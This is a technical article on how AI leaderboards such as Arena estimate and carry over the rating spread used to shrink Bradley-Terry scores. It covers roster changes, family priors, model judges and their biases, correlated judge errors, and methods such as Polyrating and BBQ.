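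The result will also depend on how much the true spread changes between rounds. In the table's first row, a frozen spread is more accurate than a re-estimated one if the true spread changes by less than about 40%. In the second row, the limit is about 20%.

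## Do earlier AI models tell us the spread of the next ones?

A spread estimated from earlier models and then held fixed is useful only if the new models differ from one another about as much as the earlier ones did. Phelan and Whelan had good reason to expect this in baseball, where the same 30 teams play every season, but AI leaderboards keep adding new models.

### Exchangeability

Competitors are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, we know nothing that distinguishes one from another. Formally, swapping any two names leaves our joint probability distribution for the strengths unchanged. Exchangeable competitors can differ greatly in strength, as long as we can't tell in advance which are strong. Whelan's first requirement for a fair prior, the interchange of competitors, is the same condition.

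Using one round's spread for the next also assumes that competitors vary by the same amount around their average in both rounds. The averages can differ. If 30 new models replaced 30 old ones and each was 200 Elo points stronger than the one it replaced, the old spread would still be correct, because the log-strengths sum to zero within each round. A change in the average makes the old spread inaccurate when strong new models share a leaderboard with weak old ones.

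Baseball teams aren't perfectly exchangeable either, since last year's champion will probably be good again. Phelan and Whelan ignore that information to be fair. We usually know much more about an AI model before its first vote, including its release date, developer and often some benchmark scores.

### How roster changes affect the average and the spread

The earlier example had ten models with log-strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9. The table shows how their average and true spread change when the roster changes.

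| Change to the roster | Rise in the average (Elo points) | New spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Add two models at 1.2 | 35 | 0.64 |
| Retire the two weakest | 33 | 0.36 |
| Add two at 1.2 and retire the two weakest | 68 | 0.52 |
| Add ten copies of an average model | 0 | 0.35 |
| Add ten copies of the best model | 78 | 0.57 |

Adding strong models widens the spread and retiring weak ones narrows it, so the two changes can cancel out. In the fourth row, the spread is almost the same as before, but a model that used to be average is now rated 68 points below average, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

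Arena's roster changes in all of these ways. Under the policies in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena may stop using a model in new comparisons if the model is no longer publicly available, its series has a newer version, or several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models. Many old models still remain on the leaderboard. The version of 22 November 2026 in Arena (2026) has 427 models, including LLaMA 13B and Alpaca 13B from early 2023.

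A retired model is also never compared with later ones. In June 2023, OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a new one, and the March version left Chatbot Arena. LMSYS later found that the March version was rated 1201 and its replacement 1152, but could not rule out that the older model had benefited from not being compared with newer ones. LMSYS brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes its results were still strong. A leaderboard can bring back a few retired models in every round to keep old and new ratings on one scale.

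Near-copies are common too. Arena lists eight versions of DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, all with scores between about 1415 and 1425, and lists some models once for each reasoning setting. Besides moving the average and the spread, near-copies make the estimate of the spread look too certain. Phelan and Whelan's formula gives a relative uncertainty of 22% for ten models and 16% for twenty, even if ten of the twenty are near-copies that add almost no information.

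### What this costs a new frontier model

Suppose a new model is truly 1.0 above the roster's average, and the leaderboard shrinks its rating with σ = 0.5 after 25 comparisons. The shrinkage factor B is 0.61, so the model's rating will average 0.61, about 68 Elo points too low. (The exact condition, which allows for the model's lopsided record against average opponents, gives about 0.57.) Shrinkage raises the typical error from 69 points to 80.

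This could easily change which model ranks first. If an established model had a true log-strength of 0.8 and 2,500 comparisons, the new model, which is better, would rank above it 69% of the time on raw ratings but only about 23% of the time after shrinkage.

The error shrinks fairly quickly with more votes, and its average falls below 10 points after about 260 comparisons. Under the assumed prior, only one model in 44 would be this far above average, so occasional errors of this size are an expected part of the tradeoff. But if new models are usually much better than the old ones, the leaderboard will underrate nearly all of them.

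### The spread on Arena's leaderboard

To show how much the spread has changed, the table gives the standard deviation of Arena's published scores at four dates, in Elo points. We calculated these figures from every model on the public text leaderboard, including retired models, and weighted each listed version equally. The top groups follow the published ranking.

| Date | Models | All models | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10 |
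|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | 17 | 113 | – | – | 98 |
| 25 June 2025 | 209 | 130 | – | 42 | 23 |
| 5 December 2025 | 280 | 113 | 34 | 20 | 15 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 421 | 121 | 20 | 13 | 9 |

The scores come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) and a later table from Arena. The 2023 scores use the old Elo rule. The margins of error in the latest table fit the standard Elo scale. A model with 4,273 votes has a margin of ±10 points, as the 2/√n rule predicts on that scale. If the scores were natural log-strengths multiplied by 400, the margin would be ±24.

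The spread of all models hardly changed, at 113 in 2023, 113 in December 2025 and 121 in November 2026. But the spread within each top group fell by more than a third in the last year of that period. Sampling error explains very little of the remaining differences, since subtracting its variance only lowers the latest top-ten spread from 9.4 to 9.0.

Part of the fall in the spread comes from the longer list. The top 100 made up 36% of the models in December 2025 but only 24% in November 2026. Among the top 36% at each date, the spread fell from 34 to 27 points, about a fifth.

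The June 2025 figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. The later scores probably include style control, an adjustment for features such as the length of an answer, and the June scores appear not to. Claude 3 Opus led LLaMA 13B by 448 points in June 2025 but by 351 that December, although the two models had almost the same votes both times. So a change in the statistical method can change the spread by a fifth or more even if the models stay the same.

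New kinds of votes could have a similar effect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. These chats have longer and harder requests, and Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner. Arena's usual method counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls ratings together, so adding votes without ties could push them apart. A leaderboard that carries over a spread should estimate it with the same method, the same kind of votes and the same judge as the new round.

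The choice of models matters even more than the date. The next table shows how much of a raw rating would remain after shrinkage with 25 comparisons, depending on which models from November 2026 we use to estimate the spread.

| Models used to estimate the spread | σ (log-strength) | B after 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All 421 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Top 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

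With the top-ten spread, a model would need about 1,400 comparisons to keep half of its raw rating. That might be right for a company choosing among the ten leading models for everyday chat, but it could be badly wrong for specialised work, where the same models may differ much more. Choosing the top ten by their scores also guarantees a narrow group, so the figure applies to models already rated as leaders, and a new model may not turn out to be one of them.

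The average has also changed, rising from 1288 in December 2025, about the score of Amazon Nova Pro, to 1339 in November 2026, about the score of GPT-5 nano. Neither score is a sensible starting guess for a new frontier model.

The scores of older models barely changed between those dates, so we can roughly estimate the newcomers' scores by comparing the two tables. The 141 models that account for the growth averaged about 1440, with a standard deviation of about 50. They were typically 150 points above the December average, and their scores varied less than half as much as those of the models already on the list.

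If the newcomers had each received only 25 even comparisons, their raw ratings would have had a typical error of 69 points. Shrinking them toward the December average with the December spread would have reduced this only to 67, because the wrong average would have added almost as much error as the shrinking removed. A prior with the newcomers' own average and spread would have cut the error to about 41. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on predicting the average rating of new models.

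### Giving the prior a better centre

One remedy is to let the prior mean depend on what we know about a model before the votes. If mᵢ is the predicted log-strength of model i, we replace the prior mean of zero with mᵢ and get

rating = B × raw rating + (1 − B) × mᵢ.

The spread used in B is now τ, the standard deviation of the prediction errors, so B = τ²/(τ² + s²). If the predictions are useful, τ is smaller than the spread of the models themselves.

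The prediction could use a model's release date, size or benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a table of models with their release dates, estimated training compute and a combined measure of capability. We would fit a regression of earlier models' ratings on these quantities and use it to predict the new models' ratings. We would then need to assume only that models are exchangeable after allowing for these known differences, which is weaker than assuming they are exchangeable without any adjustment.

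It also assumes that the old relationship still holds. According to Arena, the average score of its top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 almost three years later, or roughly 160 points a year. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the top five gained only about 40. Extending the earlier trend would have put the newest models over 100 points too high. In the example of the 141 newcomers, a smaller mistake of 50 points in predicting their average would raise the typical error from 41 points to about 52, still well below the 69 for raw ratings.

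Fairness is a stronger objection on a public leaderboard. Suppose two models have identical records from 25 even comparisons, but better benchmark scores give one a prior mean 0.5 higher. With τ = 0.3, that model's rating would be about 56 points higher. A developer could gain points by training for the benchmarks. A prior based only on release date would be harder to exploit, but it would still put a new model ahead of an old one with the same results.

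### Families of models

Another approach splits each log-strength into a part shared by the model's family and a part of its own:

λᵢ = family effect + individual effect.

The two parts have separate spreads, σ_f between families and σ_w within them. The total variance is σ_f² + σ_w², and the correlation between two members of a family is

ρ = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_w²).

Suppose σ_f² is 0.20 and σ_w² is 0.05, so the total spread is still 0.5 and ρ is 0.8. If we know one member of a family is at 0.9, the prior for a new member has a mean of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.3. A new member with a true log-strength of 1.0 and 25 comparisons is then rated 0.82 on average, which is 31 points too low instead of 68.

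Grouping models into families also handles near-copies. Eight versions of a DeepSeek model would provide plenty of information about the spread within families, but would count as little more than one model when we estimate the spread between families.

This statistical model assumes that we can sort AI models into families and that members of a family all resemble each other equally. Neither assumption clearly holds when one company builds a model on another's published weights. New versions are also usually better than old ones, so the prior should probably also account for release date. A company's first model has no relatives, so the prior would pull it toward the general average, while a rival's new model would benefit from its predecessors' record.

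### Priors with heavier tails

Under a normal prior, a model far above average is very unlikely. A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t distribution, gives outliers a higher probability, so it pulls extreme ratings less. It describes a group in which most models are similar and a few are far from the rest.

A t-distributed prior can shrink a frontier model's rating more than a normal prior does. Suppose both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the t distribution has four degrees of freedom. A raw rating of 1.0 with a sampling error of 0.4 then shrinks to 0.48 under the t prior and 0.61 under the normal prior. The t distribution puts more probability near zero as well as in the tails, so it shrinks moderately high ratings more. It shrinks ratings less than the normal prior only when the raw rating is above about 1.4. With the same sampling error, a raw rating of 2.0 shrinks to 1.58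 under the t prior and 1.22 under the normal prior.

Heavy tails therefore help with a rare outlier, but they don't help much when nearly all new models are stronger than the old ones, because the prior is still centred too low.

### Giving old rounds less weight

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they use results from an earlier clinical trial whose patients may have been different. One solution is a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

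prior for σ ∝ (likelihood of σ from the old round)ᵃ × initial prior for σ.

At a = 1, the old results count in full, and at a = 0 we ignore them. At a = 0.5, a hundred old observations carry about as much weight as fifty new ones.

Replacing 2N with 2Na in both the shape and the rate of Phelan and Whelan's Gamma hyperprior has nearly the same effect. This keeps the mean the same and multiplies the standard deviation by 1/√a. For Arena's top 50 models, the relative standard deviation is 10% at full weight (a = 1), but the spread fell by 37% between December 2025 and November 2026. To bring that change within two standard deviations, a would have to be about 0.3.

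The discount makes the hyperprior wider without moving its centre, so it suits a spread that could either grow or shrink better than one that keeps shrinking. The value of a is hard to estimate from only two rounds, so people would have to choose it by judgement and check whether other values change the ranking.

### Ratings that change over time

Other systems carry over each competitor's own rating and let it change. Glicko, which Glickman designed for chess, stores a rating and its standard deviation for every player. When a player is inactive, Glicko increases the uncertainty:

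new variance = old variance + c² × time since the last games.

Microsoft's TrueSkill, designed to match players in online games, also keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player. It adds a little variance before each game so that old results gradually lose influence.

Dynamic versions of Bradley-Terry replace each fixed log-strength with a curve, λᵢ(t). In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) weight every result by how close it is to time t, then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The bandwidth controls how wide a period around t the fit draws on. This helps with sparse data, because a team that plays no games in one round can still get a rating from its games in nearby rounds. However, the method assumes that the chances of winning change smoothly over time.

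These methods may be useful for hosted models, which companies can change without notice, though LMSYS prefers to give each dated version its own entry. But they carry over a model's own history, and a new model has none. Glicko normally starts newcomers at 1500 with a standard deviation of 350 points. With a prior that wide, a model would keep 96% of its raw rating after 25 even comparisons.

Letting the spread change from round to round seems more promising than treating a company's latest model as one continuing competitor, because that competitor's strength would jump at each model release, contrary to the smoothness assumption. Whelan needed 16 hockey seasons to estimate how much the spread varied. Arena has now published the full history of its leaderboards, but successive leaderboard releases share most of their models, so hundreds of releases contain far fewer than hundreds of independent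 examples.

### The case for freezing

Freezing the spread still has advantages. If a leaderboard publishes σ before voting opens, nobody can suspect the operator of choosing the value that puts a favoured model first. Re-estimating σ every day, by contrast, can change a model's rating because of votes on models it was never compared with.

A frozen spread also makes the current round harder to manipulate. Suppose a company enters ten near-copies of an average model. In the earlier example, this would reduce a re-estimated spread from 0.5 to 0.35, and every model with 25 comparisons would keep 44% of its raw rating instead of 61%. That would help any company whose well-established model was competing with a strong newcomer. If the spread were frozen, the copies couldn't change it until the next round, so the operator would have time to remove them from the estimate.

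Reusing the spread from earlier rounds helps most when the new round is small. A spread re-estimated from a small round can easily come out as zero, which would tie all the models, and even an outdated spread avoids that.

The changes measured on Arena are close to the size at which a frozen spread stops working better than a re-estimated one. For small rounds, the earlier calculation put that size at about 20% to 40% of the true spread. The spread of Arena's top 50 fell by 37% in under a year. The comparison is rough because the calculation assumed a spread of 0.5, far wider than the top 50's.

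A leaderboard's operators can keep most of these advantages by fixing a rule in advance instead of a single number. Before voting opens, they could publish the list of earlier models they will use, count each family once, set separate prior means for new and established models, and fix the date when they will next update these choices. Setting separate means violates Whelan's first requirement, so the operators of a public leaderboard would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies treating newcomers differently.

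## Can a spread learned from human votes be used with model judges?

A spread estimated from earlier rounds can also be wrong if the judge changes, even when the AI models stay the same. Human votes are slow to collect, so people running a leaderboard might estimate the spread σ from an earlier round of human votes and then use a model judge for the new round. This works only if a given difference in quality produces the same odds of winning under both kinds of judge.

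### The scale depends on the judge

Suppose a judge perceives the true difference in quality between two answers plus a random error. If the errors follow a logistic curve of width b, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, and the log-odds of a win are the quality difference divided by b. A judge with errors twice as wide gives log-odds half as large for every pair. This puts the estimated log-strengths half as far apart, so their spread σ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the AI models have not changed.

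The votes of a single judge can't show whether the models are similar or the judge is noisy. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Who can we trust?* that, with only one judge, the fit can absorb the judge's scaling factor into the ratings.

The table shows typical errors, in Elo points on the judge's own scale, when a leaderboard uses a human spread of 0.5, and therefore B = 0.61, for a model judge after 25 comparisons.

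| Judge's log-odds relative to humans' | True σ for this judge | Correct B | Error with correct B | Error with B = 0.61 | Error of raw ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.28 | 37 | 46 | 69 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.61 | 54 | 54 | 69 |
| Double | 1.00 | 0.86 | 65 | 80 | 69 |

The spread learned from human votes shrinks ratings from the noisier judge too little, but the results are still better than the raw ratings. It shrinks ratings from the more decisive judge so much that the raw ratings would be better.

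### Random votes and consistent biases

Judges can also differ in how often they guess. If a judge votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula with probability q and tosses a coin otherwise, the chance that i beats j becomes

q × P(i beats j) + (1 − q)/2.

If a fraction q of votes reflect real preferences and the rest are coin flips, the log-odds between closely matched models are multiplied by about q. With q = 0.8, a lead of 0.5 looks like 0.40, and a lead of 2 looks like 1.42. No lead can look larger than 2.2, because even a perfect model loses a tenth of its comparisons to random votes. Random votes therefore shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so no single conversion factor is right for every pair.

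A judge's preference for the first or second answer also compresses ratings if the leaderboard balances the order of answers but doesn't account for position when fitting the ratings. A position bias of 1 in log-odds would reduce small rating gaps by about 21%.

A bias toward some feature of the answers can widen the spread instead. Suppose a judge favors long answers and some models habitually write more than others. Each model then gets a bonus for its usual length. If the bonuses have a standard deviation b and a correlation r with true strength, the apparent spread is

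√(σ² + b² + 2rσb).

With σ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the spread rises to 0.58 if length is unrelated to strength (r = 0) and to 0.70 if stronger models write more (r = 0.5). It falls to 0.44 if weaker models write more (r = −0.5). Length differences that vary from prompt to prompt don't favor any model and act more like noise.

More votes don't remove such a bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for length, the judge's own model family and position to the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper fits this formula to GPT-4's comparisons and scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversation tasks. The estimated effects were 0.163 per standard deviation of extra length (28 Elo points), 0.411 for belonging to the judge's family (71 points), and 0.165 in favor of the second answer (29 points). The correction reversed the order of roughly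 one pair of models in ten.

Some details of these results need checking. The printed interval for the position effect, −0.253 to +0.076, isn't centred on the estimate of −0.165. It would be if the upper limit were −0.076, so a minus sign is probably missing. The correction also raised the ratings of models from affiliated providers, whereas removing favoritism should lower them. The family effect has no margin of error.

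### Several verdicts on one prompt

Model judges are cheap, so it is tempting to ask ten of them about the same two answers and count ten comparisons. But the judges may all fall for the same mistake, and one model may simply have answered that prompt better. If verdicts come in groups of m with correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of independent verdicts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

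If 200 verdicts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent verdicts. For σ = 0.5, the shrinkage factor should be 0.69, but counting all 200 verdicts as independent gives 0.93, so the leaderboard shrinks the ratings too little. This raises the typical error only from 48 Elo points to 54. The larger problem is that the leaderboard would report a standard error of about 24 points, less than half the typical error.

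The same mistake inflates the estimate of the spread. Subtracting the sampling variance for 200 independent verdicts removes too little noise, so a true spread of 0.5 comes out as about 0.58. A simple correction is to weight each verdict by 1/5.5 in the log-likelihood. Averaging each group into a single comparison would overcorrect, because it would count the 200 verdicts as 20 comparisons instead of 36.

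Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often model judges make the same mistakes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and compared their verdicts with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In one example, 1,000 votes on 100 pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one side when the test treated every vote as independent (z = 2.03), but not when it treated each pair as one observation (z = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of resampled panels.

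Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave only as much information as 1.41 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. Adding open-weight judges helped more, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors.

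These figures overstate how much extra judges help a leaderboard. Two judges who are always right make no errors to correlate, yet their verdicts are identical and the second adds nothing to a rating. The relevant quantity is the correlation between verdicts. If the two models are evenly matched and each judge has an error rate e, that correlation is

1 − 4e(1 − e)(1 − error correlation).

For the three frontier judges this gives about 0.87, so together they provide only about 1.1 independent verdicts per prompt. The ten open-weight judges provide about three.

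Other panels show similar limits. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limit a panel of any size to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. A leaderboard that can collect 200 verdicts should therefore use a different prompt for each if it can.

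### Polyrating

Polyrating, the 2024 system by Dekoninck and colleagues, combines human votes with votes by model judges and benchmark results. It gives model m a rating in comparison g of

baseᵐ + Σⱼ αⱼ fⱼ(g) + Σⱼ βⱼᵐ f′ⱼ(g).

The base is the model's general rating. Each f is a feature such as the answer's length, and its weight α is the same for all models. Each f′ usually marks a task, such as coding, and β is the model's own offset for that task. Polyrating finds the MAP estimate by minimizing

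−log-likelihood + Σⱼ αⱼ²/(2σⱼ²) + Σₘ Σⱼ (βⱼᵐ)²/(2σ′ⱼ²).

The last two terms are normal priors centred on zero. A model's coding rating therefore stays close to its base rating when it has few coding votes, and moves away as votes accumulate. For a new task, Dekoninck and colleagues choose σ′ by cross-validation on the available votes rather than carrying over the spread from an earlier round. The printed objective has no penalty on the base ratings. Polyrating mainly shrinks differences within each model's record, much as HUMAINE's model shrinks disagreements between groups of voters.

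The priors also make ratings comparable across tasks. When Dekoninck and colleagues fitted each task separately and fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 points on all of them, 94 of 114 models appeared better in Chinese than overall, because Mixtral is weak in Chinese. Polyrating reduced that number to 47, and the 13 largest gains were all for models from Chinese developers.

**Biases of people and model judges.** Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how much several features affect ratings, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and model-judge votes from WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. The figures are average effects in points on Polyrating's scale.

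| Feature | Human votes | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40.8 | 48.5 |
| Position | 2.7 | 37.5 |
| Formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| Readability | 10.8 | −3.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| Repetitiveness | −4.6 | 9.1 |

The two length effects look similar only because the WildBench answers differed less in length. For an answer ten times as long, the estimated gain was 131 points with human voters and 252 with the model judge. The prompts and models also differed between the datasets, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

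The paper defines a model's strength as exp(rating/400), using base e like the formulas in Arena's post. Under this formula, a position bias of 37.5 points would give the favored answer a 52% chance of beating an equal one, compared with 55% on the standard Elo scale. The paper's leaderboard uses Arena's anchor for Mixtral and, in the separate fit, puts GPT-4o 169 points above it. That gap gives GPT-4o a 60% chance of beating Mixtral under the paper's formula and 73% on the standard scale. The published tables probably use the standard scale.

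**Rescaling benchmarks.** To use benchmark results, Polyrating treats each question as a comparison. A model that answers correctly beats one that doesn't, and otherwise they tie. Counting a tie as half a win, the first model's expected share of wins is

½ × (1 + accuracy₁ − accuracy₂).

An easy benchmark keeps these shares close to 0.5. If two models score 95% and 85%, the first gets a share of 0.55, a gap of only 35 Elo points, even if people strongly prefer it. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore multiply the share by a factor W, cap the result at 1, and choose the W whose ratings best predict the human training votes.

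As printed, the formula multiplies the whole share by W, so with W = 1.2 the first of two equally accurate models would win 60% of the time. Multiplying only the difference in accuracy by W would avoid this and is probably what was intended.

This factor converts a compressed scale to the human one, which is what we need here, but the formula for model-judge votes has no such factor, only a length term and an offset for each AI model. If a judge's log-odds are half as large as people's, a model at 1.0 needs an offset of −0.5 and a model at −1.0 needs +0.5. The prior pulls these offsets toward zero, so when human votes are scarce, the judge's compressed scale will make the human ratings too close together.

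Dekoninck and colleagues report large improvements after 10,000 human votes, including one of 77%. They define improvement as the percentage of extra votes a separate fit needs to predict equally well, so 77% means 17,700 votes instead of 10,000, a saving of 44%. But they also call the 77% a cost reduction and say it cuts costs "up to fourfold", which would mean 77% fewer votes.

| Information added | Reported improvement | Saving under the stated definition |
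|---|---|---|
| Other tasks, when rating hard questions | 77% | 44% |
| Other tasks, when rating Chinese questions | 60% | 38% |
| Benchmark results | 59% | 37% |
| Votes by a model judge | 41% | 29% |
| Earlier versions of the same models | 39% | 28% |

The headline 59% saving for new models comes from the benchmark experiment. The separate fits used maximum likelihood, so part of each gain may come from ordinary shrinkage rather than the added information.

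### Estimating each judge's sensitivity

Newer methods estimate how decisive each judge is along with the ratings. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(λᵢ − λⱼ))).

A judge with γ = 0.5 gives log-odds half as large as one with γ = 1, and a judge with γ near zero votes almost at random. The fit gives less weight to votes from judges with a small γ.

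The votes determine only the products γₖ(λᵢ − λⱼ). Doubling every γ and halving every log-strength changes no prediction, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the γ values to sum to zero. The spread of the log-strengths therefore depends on which judges are on the panel. Suppose two equally sensitive judges both have γ = 1, and a third judge with an eighth of their sensitivity joins. The three values become 2, 2 and 0.25, and every log-strength halves.

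Xu and colleagues had ten model judges compare answers from 20 early Chatbot Arena models. The ratings they published for these models have a standard deviation of 0.55 when all judges count equally and 0.40 with the judge-aware method, even though both sets of ratings use the same votes.

The judge-aware ranking agreed better with human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.9955 instead of 0.9699, and moved GPT-4 from third to first. Xu and colleagues also report that its confidence intervals were about 5% narrower, but the ratings were 27% closer together, so the intervals were wider relative to the spread.

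In simulations with judges of varying sensitivity, the judge-aware intervals contained the true ratings close to 95% of the time. Intervals computed as if all judges were alike contained them less often as votes accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. In a test with 45 AI models and 18 judges, the judge-aware ratings stabilized with fewer votes. However, the test compared each method with its own results on the full data, so it measured stability rather than accuracy.

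The method uses maximum likelihood with no prior on the log-strengths, and it assumes judges err independently. A high γ also doesn't mean a judge is right. If most judges favor long answers, a judge who does so consistently will appear very sensitive. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a similar model, which divides each rating gap by a judge-specific factor. That model uses preference probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. These probabilities are calculated from the scores a judge's network assigns to possible next words, so the model works only with open-weight judges. When eight such judges ranked news summaries, the model raised the average rank correlation with human scores only from 0.494 to 0.505.

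### Raters who sometimes guess

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use the coin-toss formula given earlier and estimate a separate q for each rater. Their method, BBQ, puts a Beta prior on q and a Gamma prior on exp(λ), and finds the MAP estimate with an EM algorithm. At each step it calculates the probability that a vote was informed:

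qP / (qP + (1 − q)/2),

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed result. For a rater with q = 0.8, a win by a 90% favorite gets a weight of 0.88, and an upset against the same favorite gets 0.44. These weights then update the ratings and each rater's q.

Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters in eight datasets or subsets and checked how often each method found the same best competitor as a reference ranking. For image-compression methods judged by unscreened raters, BBQ succeeded 61% of the time and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without rater quality 24%. With screened raters both succeeded about 99% of the time. On HUMAINE's data the figures were 98.5% and 97.4%. Agreement with the whole reference ranking hardly differed between the methods, so the gains were mostly about first place and careless raters. (Aczel and Theis worked at Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind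 of evaluation, and it funded the image-compression study.)

With BBQ, a spread estimated from one set of judges can be used with another if the two differ only in how often they guess, because BBQ's log-strengths describe informed votes. The shape of the Gamma prior sets the spread, and a shape of about 4.5 corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the logarithm of a Gamma variable has a skewed distribution, so this prior violates Whelan's requirement that winning and losing be interchangeable. Also, when models are closely matched, little more than the product of q, the share of informed votes, and the rating gap can be estimated from the votes. Whether a small product is attributed to guessing or to similar models therefore depends largely on the priors.

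### Converting a spread from one judge to another

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Aczel and colleagues test a spread carried from human voters to a model judge. The judge-aware formula could support it if the human voters were included as one of the judges and their γ were fixed at 1. The log-strengths would then stay on the human scale whatever other judges joined the panel. For a model judge with sensitivity γ and n independent, evenly matched comparisons, the shrinkage factor would be

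B = n / (n + 4/(γσ)²).

With γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a model would need 100 comparisons by a model judge to keep 61% of its raw rating, the same share it keeps after 25 human votes.

Estimating γ requires people and the model judge to compare some of the same AI models. The estimate also treats the human voters as a single judge, although they differ from one another. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had psychiatrists rate possible answers to clinical questions. They gave each expert a separate slope and offset in a Bradley-Terry model because some experts separate the options more sharply than others.

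One slope per judge still isn't enough if the judge and the voters disagree about particular AI models. Suppose the human spread is 0.5, the judge's slope is 0.8, and the judge's tastes add independent shifts to the models' ratings with a standard deviation of 0.3. The judge's spread is then √((0.8 × 0.5)² + 0.3²) = 0.5, the same as the human spread, so B would be correct for estimating the judge's own ratings. But even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, the best prediction of a model's human rating would have a typical error of 52 Elo points.

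If the aim is only to shrink the judge's own ratings, leaderboard operators can avoid the conversion by having the judge compare saved answers from earlier models and estimating the spread from those verdicts. This takes no new human votes, but the estimate has to use the effective number of verdicts, and the new round has to use the same judge and prompt.

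## What changes on a leaderboard when its ratings are shrunk?

Shrinking barely changes ratings based on thousands of votes, so it matters mainly for single-topic leaderboards, small expert panels and models listed before they have many votes.

### How Arena rates models now

Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has stabilized. If people voted on the model anonymously before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles occur. This keeps the most heavily sampled models from dominating the fit, but it also makes the scores more variable. Arena now calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of refitting the ratings to many resampled sets of votes. For shrinking these scores, the published intervals are a better source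 of the sampling error s than 2/√n, which ignores the weights.

Arena's descriptions of its main leaderboard mention no penalty on large ratings. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton gives the earlier code's objective as plain maximum likelihood, with ties counted as half-wins. When LMArena (now Arena) released its current ranking package, Arena-Rank, it listed the new weights and intervals but no shrinkage, and the changelog up to 26 October 2026 doesn't mention shrinkage. The package does seem to offer a penalty, since *RSI Arena* uses one from Arena's software. Arena's side projects have also used the extended method that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, which includes an optional penalty.

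Next to each score, Arena shows a raw rank and a rank spread, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

Arena's wording omits "other", so taken literally it would count the model itself and make every worst rank one place too low. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when one is clearly better. Suppose A's interval runs from 1,100 to 1,110, B's from 1,080 to 1,090, and C's from 1,070 to 1,120. A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and B's is 2 to 3, so they count as tied although A's whole interval is above B's.

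### Where shrinking would matter

With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 comparisons against evenly matched opponents, the shrinkage factor B is 0.98. A model 1.0 above average would lose 2.7 Elo points, or 3.5 if all its opponents were average. Its 95% margin of error is over 20 points, so readers would be unlikely to notice the change.

Arena's Expert board uses 5.5% of prompts, so a model with 1,000 votes overall would have about 55 on that board if its share of Expert prompts is typical. The table uses the even-match formula to show how much shrinking lowers the rating of a model 1.0 above average.

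| Situation | Comparisons | B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's minimum for listing | 1,000 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Expert board, same model | 55 | 0.77 | 39 |
| Physician panel from the earlier example | 40 | 0.71 | 50 |
| Early listing | 25 | 0.61 | 68 |

Established boards can also lose votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes cast since 1 July, which left at most 12 days of voting.

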